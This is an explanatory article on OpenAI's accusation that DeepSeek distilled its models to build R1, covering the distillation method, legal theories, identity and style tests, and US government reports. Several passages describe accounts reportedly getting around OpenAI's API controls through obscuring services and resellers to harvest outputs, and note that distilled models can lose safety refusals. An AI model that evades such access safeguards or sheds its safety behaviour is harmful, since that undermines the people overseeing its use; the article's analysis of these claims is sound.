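# OpenAI's response to DeepSeek and its accusations of model distillation

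## The release of R1 and OpenAI's accusation, January and February 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek released R1, a language model close in ability to the best one that OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, then offered to the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the model. Two days later OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have trained on the output of OpenAI's models. This practice is called distillation, and OpenAI's terms of use forbid using it to build a competing product. OpenAI went on to press the complaint with the US government, and later in 2025 it released language models that anyone can download.

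### R1 and the market

Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI had the best-known one, o1, which it had previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December. DeepSeek let users read R1's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces while working through a problem, whereas OpenAI hid o1's.

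DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone could download its trained parameters and build on them. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that R1 was not fully open source because the training data stayed private. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. An early review, *On DeepSeek's r1*, placed R1 slightly below o1 in quality. NDTV (2025) reported DeepSeek's claim that R1 cost 20 to 50 times less to use than o1, depending on the task.

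Investors took about a week to react. On Monday 27 January the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% and shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models, fell 17%. Reuters put Nvidia's loss of market value at $593 billion, in a story the Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran as *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Bloomberg put it at $589 billion, in a story carried by The Edge Singapore. Either figure is the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock-market history, and roughly double the previous record of $279 billion. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% the next day.

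Part of the alarm came from many people misreading DeepSeek's estimate that the computing used to train V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.5 million. That estimate left out the cost of turning V3 into R1, as well as spending on staff, data and chip purchases.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the term for training a small model to imitate a large one, so that the owner could deploy the small model, which is cheaper to run.

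They worked with images and speech, but the method carries over directly to text. A language model gives every possible next word $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value evens the probabilities out. If the teacher's probabilities are $p_i$ and the student's are $q_i$, training adjusts the student to reduce the cross-entropy

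$$C = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose that only three words can follow "She poured the milk into the". The teacher gives "cup" a probability of 0.70, "jug" 0.25 and "piano" 0.05, while an untrained student gives them 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. The student's loss is about 0.95, and would fall to about 0.75 if it matched the teacher. Each training step changes a word's score in proportion to the gap between the two probabilities, so the scores for "cup" (a gap of 0.20) and "jug" (0.05) rise and the score for "piano" (0.25) falls. The student learns that "cup" is the best answer and that "jug" is a much more plausible alternative than "piano". Raising the temperature to 2 changes the teacher's probabilities to roughly 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, which gives the less likely words more weight in training.

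The probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry a surprising amount of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test set. When they also trained it to match the probabilities of a large network, it made 74 errors, while the large network made 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had learned what a 3 looks like only from the small probabilities the large network gave to 3 when shown other digits.

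An outsider usually cannot do this, because the model's owner keeps the full table of probabilities. The outsider can get only text, through the API, the paid interface that lets outside programs send requests to a company's model. Training then treats each word that comes back as the only correct one. If the teacher writes "cup", the target becomes 1, 0, 0, and the training step lowers the student's probability for "jug" as well as "piano". Over many requests, the teacher will write "jug" about a quarter of the time, so on average the student learns the same probabilities, but with more noise and from many more requests. People who look for distillation are therefore interested in large volumes of traffic from one customer.

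Distillation is cheap enough for a university to do. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives the example of Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers made in 2023 by training Meta's open-weight model Llama on answers from an OpenAI model. Companies also routinely distil their own models, for instance to fit one onto a phone, and DeepSeek itself published six smaller models that it had distilled from R1. OpenAI objected to distilling a model without its owner's permission.

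### From praise to accusation

Altman's first public response, on the evening of the market fall, was friendly. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported that he called R1 "an impressive model", particularly for its price, and promised that OpenAI would "deliver much better models". He added that having a new competitor was invigorating and that computing power mattered more than ever.

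Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, was more generous, congratulating DeepSeek on an "o1-level reasoning model" and writing that its research paper showed the company had "independently found some of the core ideas" that had led OpenAI to o1. Those ideas were chiefly the use of reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. Chen thought the public reaction was overblown, especially about cost. His remark about independent discovery is awkward for the accusation that followed but does not contradict it, because a company can develop a method independently and still use someone else's data with it.

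On Tuesday 28 January, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled knowledge out of OpenAI models". He did not describe the evidence. When asked about intellectual property theft, he said only that it was possible.

OpenAI responded on Wednesday 29 January in a statement that Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) printed at length. The company said it knew of unnamed groups in China "actively working" to replicate American models, using distillation and other methods. It was far more cautious about DeepSeek, saying it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more.

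The coverage dropped most of that caution. Semafor ran the statement under a headline that used the word "accuses" without qualification. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had seen "evidence of distillation", which Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* called "proof". OpenAI is partly to blame, since it evidently spoke to the Financial Times in stronger terms than in its written statement. But when Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*, asked for details of distillation by DeepSeek, OpenAI declined to give any. It said that it worked with Microsoft to identify attempts at distillation and cut off the accounts responsible.

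The most specific allegation that week came from anonymous sources cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). They said that in the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, saw people extracting a large amount of data through OpenAI's API. The researchers believed these people might be linked to DeepSeek, and Microsoft told OpenAI. The sources said the activity could have violated OpenAI's terms of service or been an attempt to get around its limits on how much data a customer may obtain. Microsoft declined to comment, OpenAI did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, and neither DeepSeek nor High-Flyer replied immediately.

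Bloomberg's report, if correct, adds a date, a channel and a suspected group to OpenAI's "indications". The link to DeepSeek is still a belief about who "may be" behind some accounts. Bloomberg did not report which OpenAI model had produced the data or whether anyone had trained on it. The autumn of 2024 was before the release of both V3 and R1, so the timing is consistent with the data being used in either model or in neither.

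OpenAI's tone then softened. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025) reported a remark he made at the end of the week about OpenAI's policy on open source. On Monday 3 February, a reporter in Tokyo asked Altman about legal action. "No, we have no plans to sue DeepSeek right now," he said, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI's Altman says 'no plans' to sue China's DeepSeek*. He said that OpenAI would continue to build good products and that he was happy to have another competitor. In a podcast released on 11 February, he acknowledged that DeepSeek "did some nice work", KrASIA reported.

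### What OpenAI's terms of use can do

OpenAI's complaint is based on a contract. Under its 2023 terms of use, customers may not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The terms also forbid automatic extraction of data. However, they assign to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any, in and to Output", a clause that Law360's *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (2025) quotes.

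The US Copyright Office holds that copyright requires a human author, so text written wholly by a model probably belongs to nobody. OpenAI has also signed away its rights, "if any", in that text, so a copyright suit against a distiller would fail even if the text were protected.

The remaining claim is breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley argued a month before R1 appeared that it would probably fail too. They accept that the terms can form a contract, since American courts require little more than a visible link to them. Their main objection is preemption. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. A ban on reusing text that copyright doesn't protect looks very much like one of those rights.

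Two cases support Henderson and Lemley. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York threw out the claim as an attempt to control copying by contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, rejected a similar suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts. He reasoned that X was using mass-market terms to create its own copyright system for material it did not own, and that such blanket terms would eliminate the public's right of fair use. Henderson and Lemley regard the Genius case as almost identical to distillation. They add that courts distrust terms whose purpose is to stop competition. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so OpenAI's terms do not bind a developer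 who simply finds ChatGPT's answers in a public dataset.

The best authority on the other side is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court in Chicago. The court enforced a licence, packaged with the product, that restricted the use of a database not protected by copyright. It reasoned that a copyright binds everyone while a contract binds only its parties, so the two are not equivalent and federal law does not override the contract. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that many courts still follow the decision, and they are unsure of the current position of the federal appeals court covering California, where OpenAI is based. Under this reasoning, a customer who accepted OpenAI's terms and knowingly trained a rival model on the output would be liable, and a court could well agree. It is less clear what OpenAI would win. *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future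 of AI IP Protection*, from the law firm Fenwick, calls a breach likely but an adequate remedy uncertain.

A bolder theory relies on trade secrets. The law lets anyone work out a rival's secret by studying its product, but *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that a customer who knowingly breaks an accepted ban on distillation loses that privilege, and that getting past technical controls makes the extraction misappropriation. Bloomberg's report about limits on data would matter here if someone proved it. But it is hard to identify a secret in OpenAI's output, because the company sends the same kind of text to every paying customer. Its hidden chains of thought are a better candidate, though a summary by IIPLA notes no evidence that distillers have obtained them in full. The Institute for Law & AI considers a trade secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current law, and warns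 that treating every breach of a website's terms as theft would leave the idea of theft without a limit.

OpenAI has another reason not to sue DeepSeek, which Altman did not mention in Tokyo. Like its competitors, it trains its models on material collected from other people's websites, many of which have their own terms of use. Henderson and Lemley point out that such companies probably gain more than they lose if courts refuse to enforce these terms. If OpenAI won a case against DeepSeek, publishers could cite the ruling in suits against OpenAI.

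### The charge of double standards

Many people immediately saw the accusation as ironic. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole* argued that OpenAI had built its business on data taken from the public without permission, sometimes against the terms of the sites it came from, and was now complaining of the same treatment. The New York Times and other publishers and authors were already suing OpenAI for copying their work to train its models. OpenAI's defence was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Henderson and Lemley had earlier described this prospect as an "uncomfortable asymmetry", in which AI companies use the world's data freely and keep control of what their own models produce.

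OpenAI's own training on published text bears on whether it has a grievance, not on whether DeepSeek distilled its models. OpenAI has a serious reply to the charge that it has no grievance. A newspaper that puts an article on the open web has often made no agreement with its readers, so the dispute is about what copyright permits. An API customer, however, has opened an account and agreed to conditions. Someone who agrees to those conditions while intending to break them has broken a promise, and someone who uses a false name to avoid being shut out has practised a deception. A person who believes that all training on published text is fair can still object to that conduct.

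The reply has some merit, but OpenAI's own conduct weakens it. Henderson and Lemley cite allegations that OpenAI trained on YouTube videos, which YouTube's terms forbid. If the allegations are true, OpenAI also ignored the conditions on data it took. The reply also depends on who opened particular accounts, what they agreed to, and whether they hid who they were. OpenAI made none of those facts public in January or February, and it had still not disclosed what evidence it had when Law360 published its analysis on 12 March.

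## Whether R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs

OpenAI had published no evidence, so the best starting point for judging its accusation was DeepSeek's own description of how it trained R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave that description when the model came out. The team published a peer-reviewed version in Nature in September 2025 and added long appendices on data and cost to the original in January 2026. The appendices are detailed enough for readers to work out where OpenAI's text could have entered the training. But DeepSeek has not released the training data, so outsiders have to take its word for what went into each stage.

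### R1's training, stage by stage

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text. V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which DeepSeek says all came from ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek concedes that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so OpenAI's text could certainly have entered the training data at this stage. But it also says that V3-Base's knowledge ends in July 2024. If that is right, the web pages contained nothing from o1, which OpenAI first previewed that September, and the OpenAI text in them came from older models such as GPT-4. The data that Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw someone extracting in the autumn of 2024 would also have come too late for these pages, though not for the later stages of training.

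DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base and called the result R1-Zero. It used problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the program gave each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, mainly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

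$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of correct attempts more likely and that of wrong ones less likely. This training never shows the model a worked solution by anyone else. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 such steps.

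OpenAI's outputs could have played little part in this stage. Another company's model could have supplied some of the reference answers, but a final answer contains no reasoning. The doubt is about V3-Base, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base was trained on a great deal of worked reasoning in mathematics and code, and that this helped it produce plausible attempts. ChatGPT presumably generated some of that reasoning.

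R1-Zero's chain of thought was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four further stages:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand starting examples. R1-Zero wrote the solutions, DeepSeek kept the correct ones, and human annotators and a language model rewrote them in a conversational first-person style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language.
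3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and the like, and trained V3-Base on all of them.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

In all four stages a language model writes, rewrites or grades some of the text, and DeepSeek could easily have used one of OpenAI's. It names its own models for these jobs, mostly V3 and R1-Zero. One sentence about the starting examples mentions only "an LLM", but DeepSeek then names V3 as the model that refined them. If OpenAI's outputs entered R1's training, the most likely route is the 200,000 general examples, because DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used to fine-tune V3. According to DeepSeek's earlier technical report on V3, an older DeepSeek model, V2.5, wrote the general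 answers in that data and people checked them. Whether those answers derive from OpenAI's outputs therefore depends on how DeepSeek trained V2.5.

DeepSeek's reported scores after each stage help show where training on OpenAI's outputs could have mattered. Codeforces is a programming contest site, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
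|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| After the starting examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 79.2% | 2061 | not reported |

R1-Zero was already within two points of both R1 and o1 in mathematics. The starting examples made the model worse at mathematics, so if DeepSeek included o1's solutions among them, those solutions did not help. Programming and general conversation improved far more in the later stages, and OpenAI's outputs could have helped there.

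Six smaller DeepSeek models have "Distill" in their names and are easy to confuse with R1. DeepSeek made them by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the same 800,000 examples. R1 was the teacher model for these six, so they are not evidence of whether R1 itself was trained on another model's outputs.

### What a copier could get from o1

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought and showed users only a summary of it and the final answer. A model trained on questions and final answers learns to state conclusions, but not the long process of trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again that makes a reasoning model good at hard problems. Anyone copying o1 through its ordinary output would have had to get that process from somewhere else.

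Other outputs from OpenAI's models were still useful for training. A developer could use o1's answers to hard problems as reference answers in reinforcement learning, and its written explanations to train a model to present solutions clearly. Older models such as GPT-4o had no hidden reasoning, so a customer could collect their step-by-step solutions in full. A developer could also use an OpenAI model as a grader or editor without including any of its sentences in the training data.

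DeepSeek took o1's benchmark scores from OpenAI's reports because, it said, the o1 API was hard to access from mainland China. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek did not train on OpenAI's outputs, since access was difficult but not impossible. DeepSeek also openly used other OpenAI models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that GPT-4 Turbo judged answers on two benchmarks and that GPT-4o labelled responses in safety tests. Some of DeepSeek's traffic to OpenAI therefore had an ordinary purpose, but running a few benchmarks would not explain the large extraction that Bloomberg's sources described.

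### DeepSeek's denial and its reviewers

R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the kinds of data it had used and told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also states in the expanded paper that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" during the cooldown, the last part of a base model's training, when developers typically use their best data.

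These denials are narrow. The statement to the reviewers covers only reasoning examples, and the one in the paper covers only intentional use during one phase of V3-Base's training. DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's models to grade answers or clean up data without making either statement false.

The reviewers were mostly impressed by how much DeepSeek had disclosed. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said he could not completely rule out that R1 had learned from OpenAI's examples, but other laboratories' results with DeepSeek's method persuaded him that it worked well enough not to need them. These replications are good evidence that DeepSeek could have built R1 without OpenAI's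 reasoning data, but much weaker evidence that it did. Many of them started from Alibaba's Qwen models, which were also trained on a lot of ChatGPT text from the web.

### Tests of R1's identity and style

Other researchers looked for traces of OpenAI in the models themselves. Soon after V3 came out in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models for this behavior. Most of the researchers work at Chinese universities and research institutes, and one is at 01.AI, a Chinese rival of DeepSeek. They asked models questions such as which company had developed them, using prompts designed to get a model to misidentify itself, and had GPT-4o mini judge the replies.

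R1 falsely claimed to be another known model or another company's product in 29% of attempts, and V3 did so in 25%. But many of the prompts already mentioned such a name. When Lee and colleagues counted only replies that introduced a name that was not in the prompt, the rates fell to 5% for R1 and 7% for V3.

Two of their other results make these numbers hard to interpret. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 28.8% on the measure where R1 scored 29%, while the version Meta trained to follow instructions scored 8.2%. A modest amount of further training can apparently remove most of the confusion, whatever its cause. Microsoft deliberately trained Phi-4 on GPT's outputs, yet the model mostly named Microsoft as its maker, so the test missed a model known to be distilled. Lee and colleagues also point out that models can pick up a false identity from web pages containing other models'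 text.

Their second test had a language model rate the similarity of two models' answers from 1 to 5. On mathematics problems, R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, the early version of o1. That score is weak evidence that R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs. Even the finished o1 scored only 4.50 for similarity to o1-preview. The two largest models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored only about 3.8 for similarity to R1 on the same kind of problems, although they were trained on its outputs. Strong models probably solve mathematics problems in similar ways.

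In March 2025, Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, published a test based on writing style. Its researchers trained three classifiers to recognise the style of four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's) and attributed a text to a family only when all three agreed. The method was almost never wrong on texts from those families, and it attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI. However, the classifiers were not trained to recognise DeepSeek's style, so they could only match R1 to one of the four families or fail to agree. They failed to agree on nearly all of Phi-4's texts, which Copyleaks took as a sign that Microsoft had trained Phi-4 independently. This is a serious failure, because Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on data generated by OpenAI's models. Copyleaks also had a commercial interest in showing that style identifies a text's source.

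A more general problem with all such tests is that by 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT's answers, including many in which it gives its own name, and any company that collected web pages would have collected them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model deliberately distilled from ChatGPT has a 90% chance of sounding like it, and that a model trained on ordinary web pages has a 60% chance. A resemblance then multiplies the odds of deliberate distillation by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a person who started at even odds should move to 60%. Better evidence would have to connect particular accounts to DeepSeek, and show that the text those accounts received was in DeepSeek's training data. OpenAI has records relevant to the accounts, and DeepSeek has the training data.

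### "DeepSeek Unmasked"

In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee concluded it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to build its model. It relied heavily on a statement from OpenAI that went well beyond the "indications" OpenAI had cited in January. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also said that some of R1's phrasing and ways of structuring reasoning resembled those of OpenAI's models.

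The point about resemblance has the same weakness as the style tests. The point about grading and filtering is more interesting, because style tests could easily miss that kind of help and DeepSeek's denials do not cover it. But the committee printed OpenAI's conclusions without the records behind them, and calling the distillation "unlawful" assumed an answer to a legal question that is still open. OpenAI wrote to the committee again in February 2026 and, Just Security reports, again accused DeepSeek employees of getting around its restrictions to harvest outputs.

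### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek and five other companies. The agencies state that DeepSeek has used an organised campaign, begun in late 2024 or earlier, to obtain synthetic training data for R1 and its other models. They call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development.

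Three agencies with access to intelligence would not publish such a claim lightly, so it deserves more weight than OpenAI's word alone. But the details don't fit R1 well. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1's release on 20 January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, well after the period the agencies give. The list may partly refer to the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough to have helped train the original R1, but the list omits o1, the model that R1 resembled and that started the dispute.

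The agencies' list of skills for DeepSeek includes legal work, question answering, creative writing and acting as a coach. It does not include mathematics, which the agencies list for Moonshot AI, another of the six companies. If the list is accurate, it fits the 200,000 general examples in R1's training better than the reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason. Readers cannot check the list, because the advisory's section on DeepSeek contains no account records, samples of the extracted text or matches with DeepSeek's training data.

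The agencies also call the $5.6 million training cost that had alarmed investors "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. But the figure covered only computing, so it left out the cost of all data. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the further cost of turning V3-Base into R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 hours of chip time at $2 an hour.

A rough calculation suggests that buying the distilled data would have added less than 5% to the $5.6 million total. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, which would have cost about $260,000 at o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens. The agencies have a better argument if they mean the money that American companies spent building the teacher models, which a distiller benefits from without paying for, but they don't estimate that amount. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale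 Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no independent accounting of DeepSeek's costs.

The agencies say the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it directed them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

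### How much distillation could explain

Even if DeepSeek did distil OpenAI's models, it could still have built most of R1's ability itself. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, discussed Chinese companies more generally in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (April 2026). She said there was "strong evidence" that they were distilling American models and that this clearly helped them, but she thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up with American companies.

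Toner reasoned that distillation produces training data, and that a developer still needs chips, algorithms and skilled researchers to turn data into a model. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of that work, she argued, but nobody can steal a whole model this way. She also argued that Chinese scientists are innovative, and that American policy would go wrong if it assumed otherwise. She acknowledged that public information does not show how large a part distillation plays.

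The agencies' "critical core" claim, made five months later, is hard to reconcile with her view. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of how much the Chinese companies wanted the data but a poor guide to how much it improved their models.

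## DeepSeek in OpenAI's case to the US government, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI had been warning Washington about Chinese AI for at least six months before DeepSeek released R1. In a July 2024 Washington Post opinion piece, Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would. He asked for stronger security, more data centres and power plants, and clearer export rules. OpenAI calls the outcome it wants "democratic AI".

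OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, a list of policies, on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1. In *AI in America* (2025), OpenAI promised to champion AI built on America's "democratic values". It asked the government to limit exports of the best models to hostile countries that might misuse them or "co-opt the IP", and to find an alternative to the "growing patchwork" of state and international regulations. Tech.co's *ChatGPT Owner on AI* highlighted OpenAI's concern about the Chinese Communist Party's global influence and its estimate that $175 billion in global funds was available for investment in AI. OpenAI was therefore already worried about China, stolen technology and state laws before R1 came out, and DeepSeek gave it an example that was well known in Washington.

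### The submission of March 2025

OpenAI used the example when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for proposals for a national AI plan. Christopher Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, sent fifteen pages on 13 March 2025. Lehane (2025) wrote that the proposals came from the Blueprint, except on copyright, where they updated it. Nearly all of them had a justification involving China:

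| What OpenAI asked for | Why, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same data whatever the law says |
| Export controls that give more countries full access to American AI and keep China shut out | Countries should build on American technology, not Chinese |
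| Bans on Chinese equipment and some Chinese models in trusted countries' data centres | They threaten privacy and could help China steal technology |
| Public support for data centres and power | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party |

Lehane played down R1, calling its reasoning "at best on par with several US models", but he thought it mattered as a gauge of the competition. He wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". This is a fair reading of R1's benchmark scores, but it is less clear why a narrow lead calls for relief from state laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had proposed that year, but a bill imposes no requirements on developers unless it becomes law. The one he named as an example was California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024.

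Lehane suggested the ban on models as one possible security condition for data centres in the most trusted countries. It covered models that "violate user privacy and create security risks", but would not have stopped an American from downloading R1.

Lehane did not mention distillation, although OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of it six weeks earlier. His closest remark was that DeepSeek's models were more willing than others to explain how to commit identity fraud and intellectual property theft, which he took to reflect the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American rights. OpenAI may not have finished reviewing the evidence. Complaining that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's text would also have been awkward in a document that asked for the freedom to train on other people's. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for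 AI is effectively over".

### DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state

Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" but gave no evidence for the first two descriptions. DeepSeek's parent company is High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, and no public record shows that the state owns a controlling share of either. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, does cite work by the company Exiger alleging that the Chinese military and government funded DeepSeek's research.

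The claim that the state controls DeepSeek is stronger if control means the power to compel. CNAS notes that Chinese laws of 2017 require all organisations to cooperate with the security services. Lehane's warning that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to alter its models or hand over user data is therefore reasonable, but it applies equally to every company in China.

The House Select Committee made more specific claims in April 2025. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee said that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company, and that it shapes its answers to fit party propaganda, as Chinese law requires. In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia had given technical support for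 a DeepSeek model that the Chinese army later used (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek.

The army's use of DeepSeek's models is a real concern, but it is poor evidence of who controls the company, because anyone can download an open-weight model. The privacy risk depends on how people use the models. DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to China, but running the downloaded model on an American server does not, and American cloud companies, including Amazon and OpenAI's investor Microsoft, offer DeepSeek's models on their own platforms. A downloaded model could still have harmful behaviour hidden in it, which is harder to check for. Lehane's description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled" goes further than the public evidence,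 which points to a private company that the Chinese state could compel to help it.

### The letter of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee a letter mainly about distillation, titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". The company accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid the source of the requests, and it described networks of unauthorised resellers. Just Security also quotes the company's claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways".

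The hidden requests are limited evidence of distillation, because OpenAI does not offer its services in China and an employee there would have to hide even to get ChatGPT's help with an ordinary email. Writing code to collect outputs for distillation is much more incriminating, if OpenAI can show it. But the company published no account records and did not explain how it had tied the accounts to DeepSeek's staff or how much text they had collected. A passage quoted by Defense One (2026) described the evidence as "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation, which is similar to the "indications" of January 2025. DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately respond, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters story.

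OpenAI also argued that distillation is a safety risk because safeguards often get lost when a developer copies a model's capabilities, which makes misuse in areas such as biology and chemistry easier. This is plausible. The new model can learn refusals from the original model's outputs, but the developer chooses the prompts and has little reason to collect refusals. OpenAI can also watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but distillation doesn't copy these safeguards because they aren't part of the model's outputs.

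Even so, a developer that doesn't care about safeguards will release an unsafe model whether or not it distils. Distillation makes the problem worse only if it makes the model more capable, so the safety argument depends on how much capability distillation adds, which is unsettled.

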